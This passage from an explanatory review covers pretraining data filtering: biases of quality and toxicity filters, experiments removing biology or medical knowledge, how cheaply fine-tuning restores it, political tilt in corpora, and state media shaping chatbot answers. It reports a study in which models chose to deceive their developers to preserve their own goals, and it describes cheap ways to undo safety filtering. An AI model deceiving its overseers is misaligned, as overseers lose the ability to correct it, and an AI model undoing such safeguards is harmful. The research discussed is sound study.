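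The choice of examples also affects which subjects a quality filter favours. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. Classifiers trained on pages linked on Reddit or cited by Wikipedia favoured news sites, while those trained on Wikipedia itself favoured subjects that Wikipedia covers well. One language detector, meant only to identify English, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of the pages it removed mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained many foreign names.

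The researchers expected the filters to score organisations' edited prose higher than pages by individuals, but found the opposite. They also found no clear link between a country's wealth and the scores of its pages. A filter's bias is therefore hard to predict without testing.

Writing style can also affect what a filter removes. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. The rewriting changed the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision on roughly one page in fifteen. A government or company that publishes its views in encyclopedic prose could gain an advantage in filtering, whether or not it was trying to influence AI models.

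### How far filters and people agree

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, models that check what users type or what a chatbot answers. The filters were C4's word list, the Hatebase list of slurs, and the Dolma and HateBERT classifiers. The researchers ran all seven on Common Crawl sentences that mentioned a gender or a region of origin.

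| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged | Central American mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

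These rates cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged, which can create differences where none exist. Suppose a word list flags ten sentences about each of two groups, and another filter flags ten more about the second group only. The word list's rate is then 100% for the first group and 50% for the second, even though it flagged the same number of sentences about each.

The 99.3% is therefore the share of flagged sentences about Central America that contained a word from C4's list, which is mostly sexual, and not the share of all sentences about the region. The guardrails may have high rates for the same reason, since they also look for sexual content. A few escort or pornography sites that repeated similar phrases could produce much of this pattern.

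Only C4's list and the three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. Hatebase flagged them less often, and the two classifiers flagged both at about the same rate. These results support a narrower conclusion than Stranisci and colleagues' claim that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups.

The systems often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other, but only 0.34 and 0.30 with Llama Guard. C4's list scored about 0.50 with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 with Llama Guard. The other filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. A developer who changes filters therefore also changes what counts as harmful.

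Human readers disagreed with the systems even more. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged. Two students can't represent the range of opinion about harmful text, and they agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = 0.46). The researchers also chose many sentences because the systems disagreed on them, and mistakes are probably more common in such sentences, so the share worth keeping among all flagged text may be lower. But Ngo and colleagues' reviewers had similarly found that less than a tenth of the text their filter marked for removal was harmful.

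### Left and right in open corpora

None of these audits measured political opinion. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured it in the data of three open models with separate pretraining corpora. Two language models labeled samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, using American parties as the guide. The figures below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

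| Training data | Documents with a political leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, final pretraining | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining (RefinedWeb) | 4.5% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining (the Pile) | 6.2% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 2.6% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, preferred answers | 2.3% | 4.46 |

In a test, the labelling missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text may be higher. Post-training data contained less political text than pretraining data, but that text was more one-sided. A left–right scale can't identify state-coordinated media, which may support a left-wing or right-wing government.

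Filtering did not necessarily cause the tilt. The corpora contained very similar stances on eight policy issues, and Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation has little effect on a corpus's overall political direction, though it may change the strength of some views. But they compared finished corpora, which also differ in their sources. Even RefinedWeb, which they count among the least curated, excludes 4.6 million blocklisted web domains, according to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023). To isolate a filter's effect, researchers would have to measure the same text before and after filtering, as Dodge and colleagues did.

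Ceron and colleagues then tested whether the models shared their corpora's views. They asked each model to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides, repeating each one 2,160 times in different wordings. For the corpora, they scored each issue as

(*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*)

where *S* is the number of documents that support a policy and *O* the number that oppose it. The average correlation between a model's positions and those in its training data was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

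This is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds, because each correlation uses only eight issues and the pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96. A model's positions would therefore match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues do not claim that the data caused the positions.

### Unequal removal and intent

Unequal removal rates don't prove that a filter's developer had a political motive, since almost every developer's filters produce them. C4's blocklist removed African American English at nearly seven times the rate of White-aligned English, but the simplest explanation is that someone reused a convenient list without testing it.

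The same uncertainty protects a developer who does have a political motive. Only about a third of C4's discards were largely sexual, which made them as mixed as those of the political filter in the worked example. An auditor who found a discard pile full of text irrelevant to the filter's stated purpose could not conclude from this that the purpose was a pretext.

A political filter could also remove only a small share of the data. In Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus, removing 44% of the left-leaning documents would balance left and right. A perfectly accurate filter would remove only 1.7% of the corpus to do this, compared with the 8% of documents that C4's blocklist removed.

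Some safety categories already cover political opinion. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) defines a category called "Ideological Harm" that includes health disinformation and "political radicalization content". Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which accounted for 22.8% of the guardrail's unsafe verdicts on sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. In Stranisci and colleagues' sample, all three guardrails flagged a sentence that the filters had passed, which accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters. A developer who cleaned a corpus with such a guardrail could remove political opinions without writing a rule about politics.

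A better test would compare documents that take opposite sides on the same subject and are similar in length, style and vocabulary. If the filter removed one side much more often, differences in quality or toxicity would be a poor explanation. This would show that the filter selects by viewpoint in effect, but evidence that the developer intended this would have to come from the labelling instructions, internal messages, or what the developer did after learning of the result.

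Outsiders rarely have what they need for such a test. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and listed ten models whose developers had not described any filtering for harmful content, including Claude, GPT-4 and Grok-2. The list also included DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek had described removing "contentious content" for V2.

### What unfiltered text contains

The main defence of filtering is that raw web text is harmful too. Mendu and colleagues had a language model label a million pages from each of three collections. It classed 4.1% of the pages from Common Crawl as toxic, 3.9% from FineWeb and 2.1% from C4. Over half of the toxic Common Crawl pages were sexual. They also gave six pretrained models the openings of web passages, cut where a harmful continuation seemed most likely. The models produced harmful text after about 10% of harmless openings and 76% of toxic ones.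 The experiment did not compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, so it doesn't show how much filtering would help.

Current filters also miss much of what they target. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, caught 51% of the toxic pages in one of Mendu and colleagues' tests, and HateBERT caught 29% in another. FineWeb had less sexual material than raw Common Crawl, but 1.6% of its pages encouraged self-harm or extreme dieting, compared with 0.9% in Common Crawl.

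Better filters could reduce both kinds of error. Mendu and colleagues trained a classifier to separate pages that promote harm from pages that discuss it, so that a developer could remove a guide to suicide and keep advice on preventing it. For sexual material, it caught 88% of the toxic pages, and 92% of the pages it flagged were in fact toxic. For ideological harm, the figures were only 57% and 64%. Many of its false alarms were pages, such as news stories, that reported hateful statements or events without endorsing them.

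## Experiments on what removing text does to a model

To learn how much removing text changes a model, researchers have to train otherwise identical models with and without that text, because comparing the removed text with the kept text cannot show the effect. *Alignment Pretraining*, by Cameron Tice and colleagues, puts the cost of training one model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, at about $35,000. Few groups have run such experiments, and most have targeted dangerous or medical knowledge.

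### Removing technical knowledge

In the best-known experiment, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a blocklist of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus without further checks.
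2. A classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored the rest, and the filter removed those above a threshold.

The classifier only had to process the documents that the blocklist flagged, less than a tenth of the corpus, so filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. For the main stage of pretraining, however, the researchers used the blocklist alone, which removed 8.4% of the documents. They applied both stages only to the last 50 billion tokens of one model's training data, where adding the classifier reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Most of the text withheld from the models was therefore chosen by a crude word list, and it probably included a good deal of ordinary biology.

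O'Brien and colleagues tested what the filtered models had lost, using multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous ones. A model could score 46% on the standard test by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

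Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a much smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on questions about them fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%, and the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above that. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose, though the results for mathematics were noisy. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that there was little knowledge for the filter to remove, so this is weak evidence about how the filter would affect a stronger model.

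When the researchers compared classifiers, a large model working from a written definition of harmful text was the most accurate on a test set of artificial documents. But when they added it as a second check behind a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the artificial documents. A political filter could likewise do well on its designers' test and still leave the model's knowledge almost intact.

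*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, describes a finer method that removes single tokens and leaves the rest of the document in place. A classifier might mark the words "insert the catheter" in an otherwise general article. The developer either replaces them with a placeholder or lets the model read them without learning to predict them. This method is the closest modern equivalent of expurgation. Rathi and Radford tried it on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous skills because models this small have none to measure.

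The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole medical documents instead gave a figure of about one-thirtieth. Both methods affected larger models more. Token filtering also reduced correct answers to common health questions by about 90%. Its main side effect was slightly worse performance in biology.

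Small increases in the classifier's error rate made token filtering much less effective. This would be a bigger problem for a political censor, whose target is harder to recognise. Rathi and Radford found that a developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold to remove far more text, but the model then loses more of its other abilities.

Removing a lot of text can also hurt performance, but only in large models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested ordinary quality filters, including a set that kept only 2.1% of the original text. With a large enough model and enough training, the unfiltered text gave better results than any of the filtered versions. This is unlikely to deter a censor, since a political filter can work by removing very little text.

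### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone with a model's parameters can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of text. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing biology by fine-tuning their models on the documents they had used to build the blocklist. The filtered models resisted for 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after pretraining. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a smaller gap. A strictly filtered model needed 92 million tokens of the missing kind of text to catch up with an unfiltered one, while a model treated after pretraining needed 13 million.

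When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on unrelated text from Wikipedia, the filtered models scored no better on the biology questions, while the safeguards added after pretraining soon wore off. This result matters more for political filtering than the deliberate attacks do, because companies that adapt an open-weight model usually train it on their own documents. Those documents would not restore knowledge of a massacre that had been filtered out, so every product built on the model would have the same gap.

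But the protection is modest in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of what the models read in pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50, and that someone could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100.

Their own experiment used models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed all viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. They then fine-tuned the models on the removed proteins. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, caught up with its unfiltered counterpart for between $47 and $79. The cost of recovery rose with model size, and the recovered models became slightly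 worse on non-viral proteins.

Other results suggest the protection is even weaker. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents making up 20% of a corpus and trained a model with about a billion parameters on the rest. The model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, roughly a thousandth of the figure in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi looked for the training settings that gave the fastest recovery. A model may also get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and format before it has relearned many facts. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, showed that the advantage of the *Deep Ignorance* models can disappear or reverse in short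 fine-tuning runs.

All these repairs work only if someone already has the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting it is the real obstacle for an attacker, since the collection of documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Maiwald and colleagues say their estimate also depends on already having the text.

Political omissions are usually much easier to repair, because the missing text often survives elsewhere and recognising it doesn't require expertise in biology. A university or newspaper could probably repair an open-weight model for a few hundred dollars in computing, plus the work of collecting the text. It could not repair a model if no copies of the text remained, or if the developer kept the parameters private.

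Besides filtering, a censor could train the model to be worse at predicting the removed documents. Glarou and Jaggi did this for one step after every 50 steps of pretraining. The billion-parameter model then needed 20 times as much medical text to recover as it did after filtering alone. Its general performance hardly changed, though it lost a little more of its knowledge of biology. The method had a larger effect on larger models.

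### Supplying the missing text in the prompt

Users who can't retrain a model can still give it the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each question with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when they were given the summary. Filtering had removed the facts, but the models could still read and use a passage about the subject.

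A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore describe a censored event accurately if it ran a search and found an honest account. That mainly helps people who already know what to ask. A government that controls the search engine could block those accounts too.

O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects. The resulting models failed test questions even when the prompt contained the answer. None of the defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text in the prompt, but few ordinary users could do both.

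However, filtering can make it harder to train a model to refuse. Rathi and Radford tried to teach their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with placeholders did much better, refusing health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did. A censor who wanted a model to be ignorant of a topic and to refuse only questions about it would have reason to prefer expurgation to removing whole documents.

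Both research teams also propose ways to give approved users information removed from the public model. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for everyone and an unfiltered one for approved users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a filtered model with a database that only approved users can consult. Either approach would make sense for research on viruses, but the Soviet *spetskhran* restricted political writings in the same way.

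### Whether removal changes values

None of these experiments shows whether filtering can change what a model favours. Tice and colleagues came closest, by varying the training text about AI for 6.9-billion-parameter models. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of intelligent machines, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. For another, they removed nothing and added invented articles, papers and stories, about 1% of the training text, in which an AI system faces a tempting choice and behaves well.

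They then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action. The last column shows results after post-training, with a system prompt that also described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Situations covered by the added text | Other situations | Covered situations, after post-training |
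|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Favourable text added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Both | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Filtering alone reduced harmful choices by about a third in the covered situations and by nearly half in the others. Adding text reduced them far more, and combining it with filtering helped little more. Without the system prompt, the post-trained model given both treatments made slightly more harmful choices than the one given only the added text (16% against 13%).

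Adding text late in training also worked. The researchers trained the unfiltered model on a further billion tokens, half of them favourable text about AI. After post-training, and again without the system prompt, that model chose the harmful action 15% of the time, almost as rarely as the model trained on such text throughout. A developer could shift an existing model's behaviour this way without repeating the expensive part of pretraining.

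The content of the added text mattered a great deal. The successful documents discussed the same kinds of choice that appeared in the test, and the researchers had written thousands of them for each situation they covered. Novels rewritten to include a kindly AI companion had much less effect. The researchers suggest that a novel teaches less about how an AI system behaves because most of its words are about plot and scenery.

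Political filtering could still have a strong effect. The blocklist in this experiment removed most discussion of AI, whether favourable or not, so it was closer to removing a subject than one side of an argument. On personality questions, the filtered model's answers moved towards random guessing, which the researchers attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. A filter that removed only unfavourable accounts could shift the balance of the remaining text much further, as in the earlier worked example.

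The test also concerned an unusual kind of belief. The researchers told the models they were AI systems, so text about AI described the role the models were playing. Text about a tax policy or a ruling party has no such connection to the model and may influence it less.

#### Opinions that move together

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) studied political opinion directly, by adding text after pretraining. The researchers wrote 200 questions about economics and had a language model answer them from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were dry and factually defensible, and mentioned no parties or politicians. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

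The right-leaning copy moved to the right on most other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning copy moved to the left. Both copies scored within one percentage point of the original model on a mathematics test. Training on a hundred answers about musical taste, which half a dozen judges had agreed sounded conservative or progressive, had a similar effect. Merely showing the original model a few of the answers in its prompt moved its opinions in the same direction, but less far.

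Some of the new answers were extreme. Graham and colleagues had another model score replies to leading questions for extremism, from 0 to 1. On questions designed to draw out hard-right views, the original model scored 0.09, the copy trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.28, and the copy trained on conservative musical taste scored 0.65. These scores come from provocative questions and a model's judgment, so they are a poor guide to everyday use. The broader shift is better established, because it also appeared in tests that didn't use a model as judge and in Google's Gemma 3.

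This is probably because a model learns in pretraining which opinions tend to go together, so changing one also changes the others. That would make it hard to change a single opinion by removing text about it, since the opinions that usually accompany it would still lead the model to it. It also means that a censor with 200 well-chosen answers could change a model's general outlook more than one who carefully filtered a single subject.

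#### Facts and dispositions

Experiments with toxic text give another reason to doubt that filtering works on values as it does on facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that filtered toxic and harmful material from pretraining and then gave the models safety training. The filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers than the unfiltered ones. Tice and colleagues saw something similar when they added stories of badly behaved AI throughout pretraining. The resulting model was worse than the unfiltered one before post-training. After both models had the same post-training, and with the system prompt, it chose the harmful action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. One explanation is that a model has to learn what bad behaviour looks like before a developer can train it to avoid it.

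O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove precise knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, but that a general disposition, such as rudeness or loyalty to a set of principles, doesn't depend on particular facts and can come from almost anywhere in the corpus. This distinction would fit these results. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic about filtering and expect their results to extend to a model's character, but they did not test this.

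Political censorship tries to control both precise knowledge, such as the date and death toll of a massacre, and dispositions, such as approval of the government responsible. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a filter could hide the massacre from a model quite well without making the model loyal to the government.

#### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of viewpoint filtering, in which researchers remove one side of a political argument from a pretraining corpus and compare the resulting models. Ceron and colleagues found that models' positions correlate with those in their training data, but did not remove any of that data. In experiments with Chinese state media, researchers trained an existing model on additional text.

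A basic test would need three models: one trained on the full corpus, one without the criticism of a particular government, and one without an equal amount of text chosen at random. At Tice and colleagues' prices, that would cost about $105,000. Researchers could test each model's factual knowledge and opinions separately, then measure how much of the missing text they had to add back to restore the facts and how much to restore the opinions. Many AI companies and universities could afford this, so the lack of such a test probably has more to do with priorities than money. Until someone runs one, claims about how well viewpoint filtering works are extrapolations from experiments that filtered text on biology, medicine and stories about AI.

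### Models that stop at a given year

Historians and computer scientists have built models trained only on text written up to a chosen date. These models give a rough idea of how a tightly restricted corpus affects a model. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a set of such models in Polish, lists an earlier series called Ranke-4B. The Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates in various years between 1913 and 1946.

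Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model called TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from Harvard's library books. They measured the probability that it and several other models assigned to the wording of descriptions of 2,344 historical events, with dates. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cut-off years than to earlier ones, while a modern model's probabilities varied little with the date of the event. TypewriterLM answered only 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, against 77% for a smaller modern model. TypewriterLM had much less training text, and all the science in it was more than a century old.

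A cut-off date is about the simplest filtering rule, but it still lets later text through, because scanned books carry modern library stamps, catalogue notes and editors' comments. Luo and colleagues report that another historical model, with 13 billion parameters and a cut-off of 1930, correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936. If a developer can't keep Roosevelt's presidency out of a corpus meant to end before he took office, a censor will struggle to remove a famous event from the modern web.

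These models might also show whether a corpus passes on the attitudes of its time. Luo and colleagues tested their model's knowledge, not its attitudes, but they argue that ordinary post-training, with answers written by modern people or models, brings back modern language and assumptions. To prevent this, they limited their training answers almost entirely to words found in the old passages the answers were drawn from. If they are right, a model could come to sound modern long before it learned about the First World War, which would fit the idea that outlook is easier to replace than knowledge.

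Even a clear finding about attitudes would be hard to apply to censorship, because a corpus from before 1913 differs from a modern one in style, subject and size as well as opinion. Comparing two versions of Ranke-4B with different end dates would be better, since they share most of their training text.

### Whether political omissions would last

The durability of filtering is most worrying for facts that appear in few documents. A filter can remove most of the accounts of a local atrocity, and ordinary fine-tuning won't restore the missing knowledge. The durability that makes filtering useful against biological weapons would then help keep the atrocity hidden.

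A model may still infer censored information from the text that remains. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes models fine-tuned only on the distances between an unnamed city and named cities. The models could then recognize the city as Paris and answer questions about it, although no training document had identified it. Similarly, a model trained on no accusations of corruption against a minister might infer the corruption from contract records, company registers and the price of the minister's house. For well-known political subjects, such evidence appears in thousands of documents that no filter for criticism would flag.

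But a model's inferences are only as good as the evidence that remains. The distances in that experiment were consistent and all pointed to the same city. A political filter would leave some neutral records and a great deal of praise, from which a model could easily infer that the government was admirable. The filter would probably remove some neutral records too, given the kind of errors that Ngo and colleagues found.

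Opinions are probably both harder to remove than facts and easier to restore. Graham and colleagues needed only 200 answers to move a model's politics in either direction, so a small set of balanced or opposing answers might correct a tilt caused by filtering. Those answers would not restore missing names or dates, so the model could sound even-handed about a government and still contain no information about the people that government had killed.

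## What deployed models say and whether training data is the cause

Companies rarely publish their chatbots' training data, so researchers looking for the effects of skewed text have to ask the chatbots political questions. They have compared answers across languages, developers and the governments being discussed. The differences are large and often suit authoritarian governments, but it is much harder to show that training data caused them.

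### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Before chatbots became popular, many language programs used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words that often appear together have similar lists. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared embeddings that other researchers had trained by the same method on two Chinese encyclopedias.

One was Chinese-language Wikipedia, which the government has blocked in mainland China since 2015. The other was Baidu Baike, owned by the search company Baidu, which reviews every edit before publishing it, makes editors register their real names, and accepts only government media as sources on sensitive subjects such as national leaders. When the two researchers tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement", the 1989 protests that the army crushed in Beijing, the site returned an error. But Baidu Baike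 had 16 million entries by 2019, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, so developers increasingly trained on it.

To measure how each corpus presented a concept, Yang and Roberts calculated

*s* = average of cos(*t*, *p*) − average of cos(*t*, *q*)

where *t* is a word for the concept, *p* stands for each word in a positive set and *q* for each word in a negative set. The cosine is higher when two words are closer together, so a higher *s* means that the concept has more positive associations. One pair of sets came from Communist Party propaganda, which contrasts stability and prosperity with chaos and decline. The other came from a general dictionary of positive and negative terms. The table shows how much higher or lower Baidu Baike scored than Wikipedia, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

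| Concept | Stability against chaos | Positive against negative in general |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | +0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action, such as protest | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | +0.70 | +0.68 |
| The Communist Party | +1.05 | +1.39 |
| People the Party praises | +0.59 | +1.17 |

Words for freedom and protest were closer to words for chaos in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, but hardly any closer to negative words in general, so the difference was quite specific to the themes of Party propaganda. Results for dissidents were inconsistent, probably because Baidu Baike had so little text about them. Wikipedia was far smaller but had more pages linking to 12 of the 18 dissidents.

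The researchers then used each set of embeddings to build programs that labelled news headlines as positive or negative, training them on the same examples. The best program was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had no reason to avoid the censored encyclopedia. But the Baidu Baike version rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively. A simpler program labelled a headline about Taiwan's president hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as negative when it used Baidu Baike's embeddings and positive when it used Wikipedia's. The human readers labelled it positive.

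Yang and Roberts could not isolate the effect of censorship, because the encyclopedias also had different contributors and covered different subjects. Censorship had affected Wikipedia too. When China blocked it in 2005, even Chinese speakers outside the mainland contributed less, since they had lost many of their readers. However, word embeddings have no post-training or run-time controls, so the differences must have come from the two corpora. Modern chatbots can have both, so researchers who test them can't assume that differences in their answers come from the training corpora.

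### State media in the training data

In six linked studies, Waight and colleagues tried to follow the influence of state media from training data to the answers of commercial chatbots. They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to Chinese government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl that has about 189 million documents in Chinese.

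A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the state articles. When two assistants read pairs just above the threshold, one judged 86% of them to involve copying and the other 95%. Of the Chinese documents, 1.64%, or 3.1 million, matched. The share was between 3% and 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, but close to the average among those about football or the weather.

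Most matching documents shared only some passages with a state article, and many were web pages that combined several unrelated items, so a match does not mean that the whole document is propaganda. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, which shows that official wording had spread widely through the rest of the Chinese web. Blocklisting those sites would still leave the other 88% in the training data.

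Commercial developers may use different data, so the researchers looked for signs that commercial models had learned the same text. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially typical of the state articles, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each phrase, and checked whether they produced something close to the second half. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as many as in a comparison set of common phrases from the Chinese web.

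This is good evidence that the models had trained on text containing official phrases, since a model is unlikely to produce ten specific words by chance. But it doesn't show how much of the training data was state media, because models memorise repeated text most easily and official phrases are repeated constantly. Some of the phrases could also have come from foreign newspapers quoting government statements.

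### What scripted news did to a model

To test how such text affects a model, Waight and colleagues further trained Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) on Chinese text. They chose it because it had seen very little Chinese. They trained one copy on news that the government had scripted, another on unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages without the state text. They matched the unscripted articles to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. They then taught each copy to answer questions with the same mostly English examples, and had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers with those of the original model.

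After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when asked about China in Chinese. If the training had no effect, the figure would be 50%. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the training used no more than 3.3 million tokens. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect.

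The models were also asked, "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy. The answers differed less on whether local elections in China were fair, because the original model had already described them as fair "to a certain extent". The model trained on ordinary web pages answered that they were fair and wrongly described China as having a multi-party system, so a model does not need state news to give a flattering answer.

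The effect spread to other languages that share written characters with mainland Chinese. It was strongest in traditional Chinese script, followed by Japanese and then Korean. The researchers found similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1.

This study is the only one of the six that changed a model's training data, so it is the best evidence of cause and effect. It may exaggerate the effect in commercial models, because the model was trained on the state news last, and later training text tends to have more influence. The effect also shrank when the researchers translated the question-answering examples into Chinese, which suggests that post-training in a language can weaken what a model has learned from the corpus in that language. The experiment added text but did not remove any.

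### Chinese questions and English questions

If state media has affected commercial models, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers to hide which language each had come from. Nine research assistants picked the answer more favourable to the subject of the question. On questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese-language version 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, they picked it 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

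The researchers then asked four models a larger set of questions about six countries and used language models as judges. The table shows how often the judge found the Chinese answer about China more favourable.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The gap was wider in each company's larger model. Several of the models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. These percentages show how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a model whose Chinese answers were always very slightly more favourable would score 100%.

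Researchers' questions may not resemble what people ask, so the team repeated the test with real ones. It used 822 questions about Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The Chinese answers were again more favourable. Half of the political requests in a sample of Chinese WildChat conversations asked for help writing something, such as a school essay, and 30% sought information or opinions. Some of the skewed text therefore probably ends up in essays and reports whose readers don't know a model wrote it.

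Chinese text is more favourable to China for reasons other than state control, including patriotism. A comparison of 37 countries helps a little to separate the effect of state control from these other causes. In each country, at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live there, so its media should supply much of the text in that language. The models described governments more favourably in the national language than in English mainly in countries with little press freedom. Where the press was freest, their descriptions were similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the national language.

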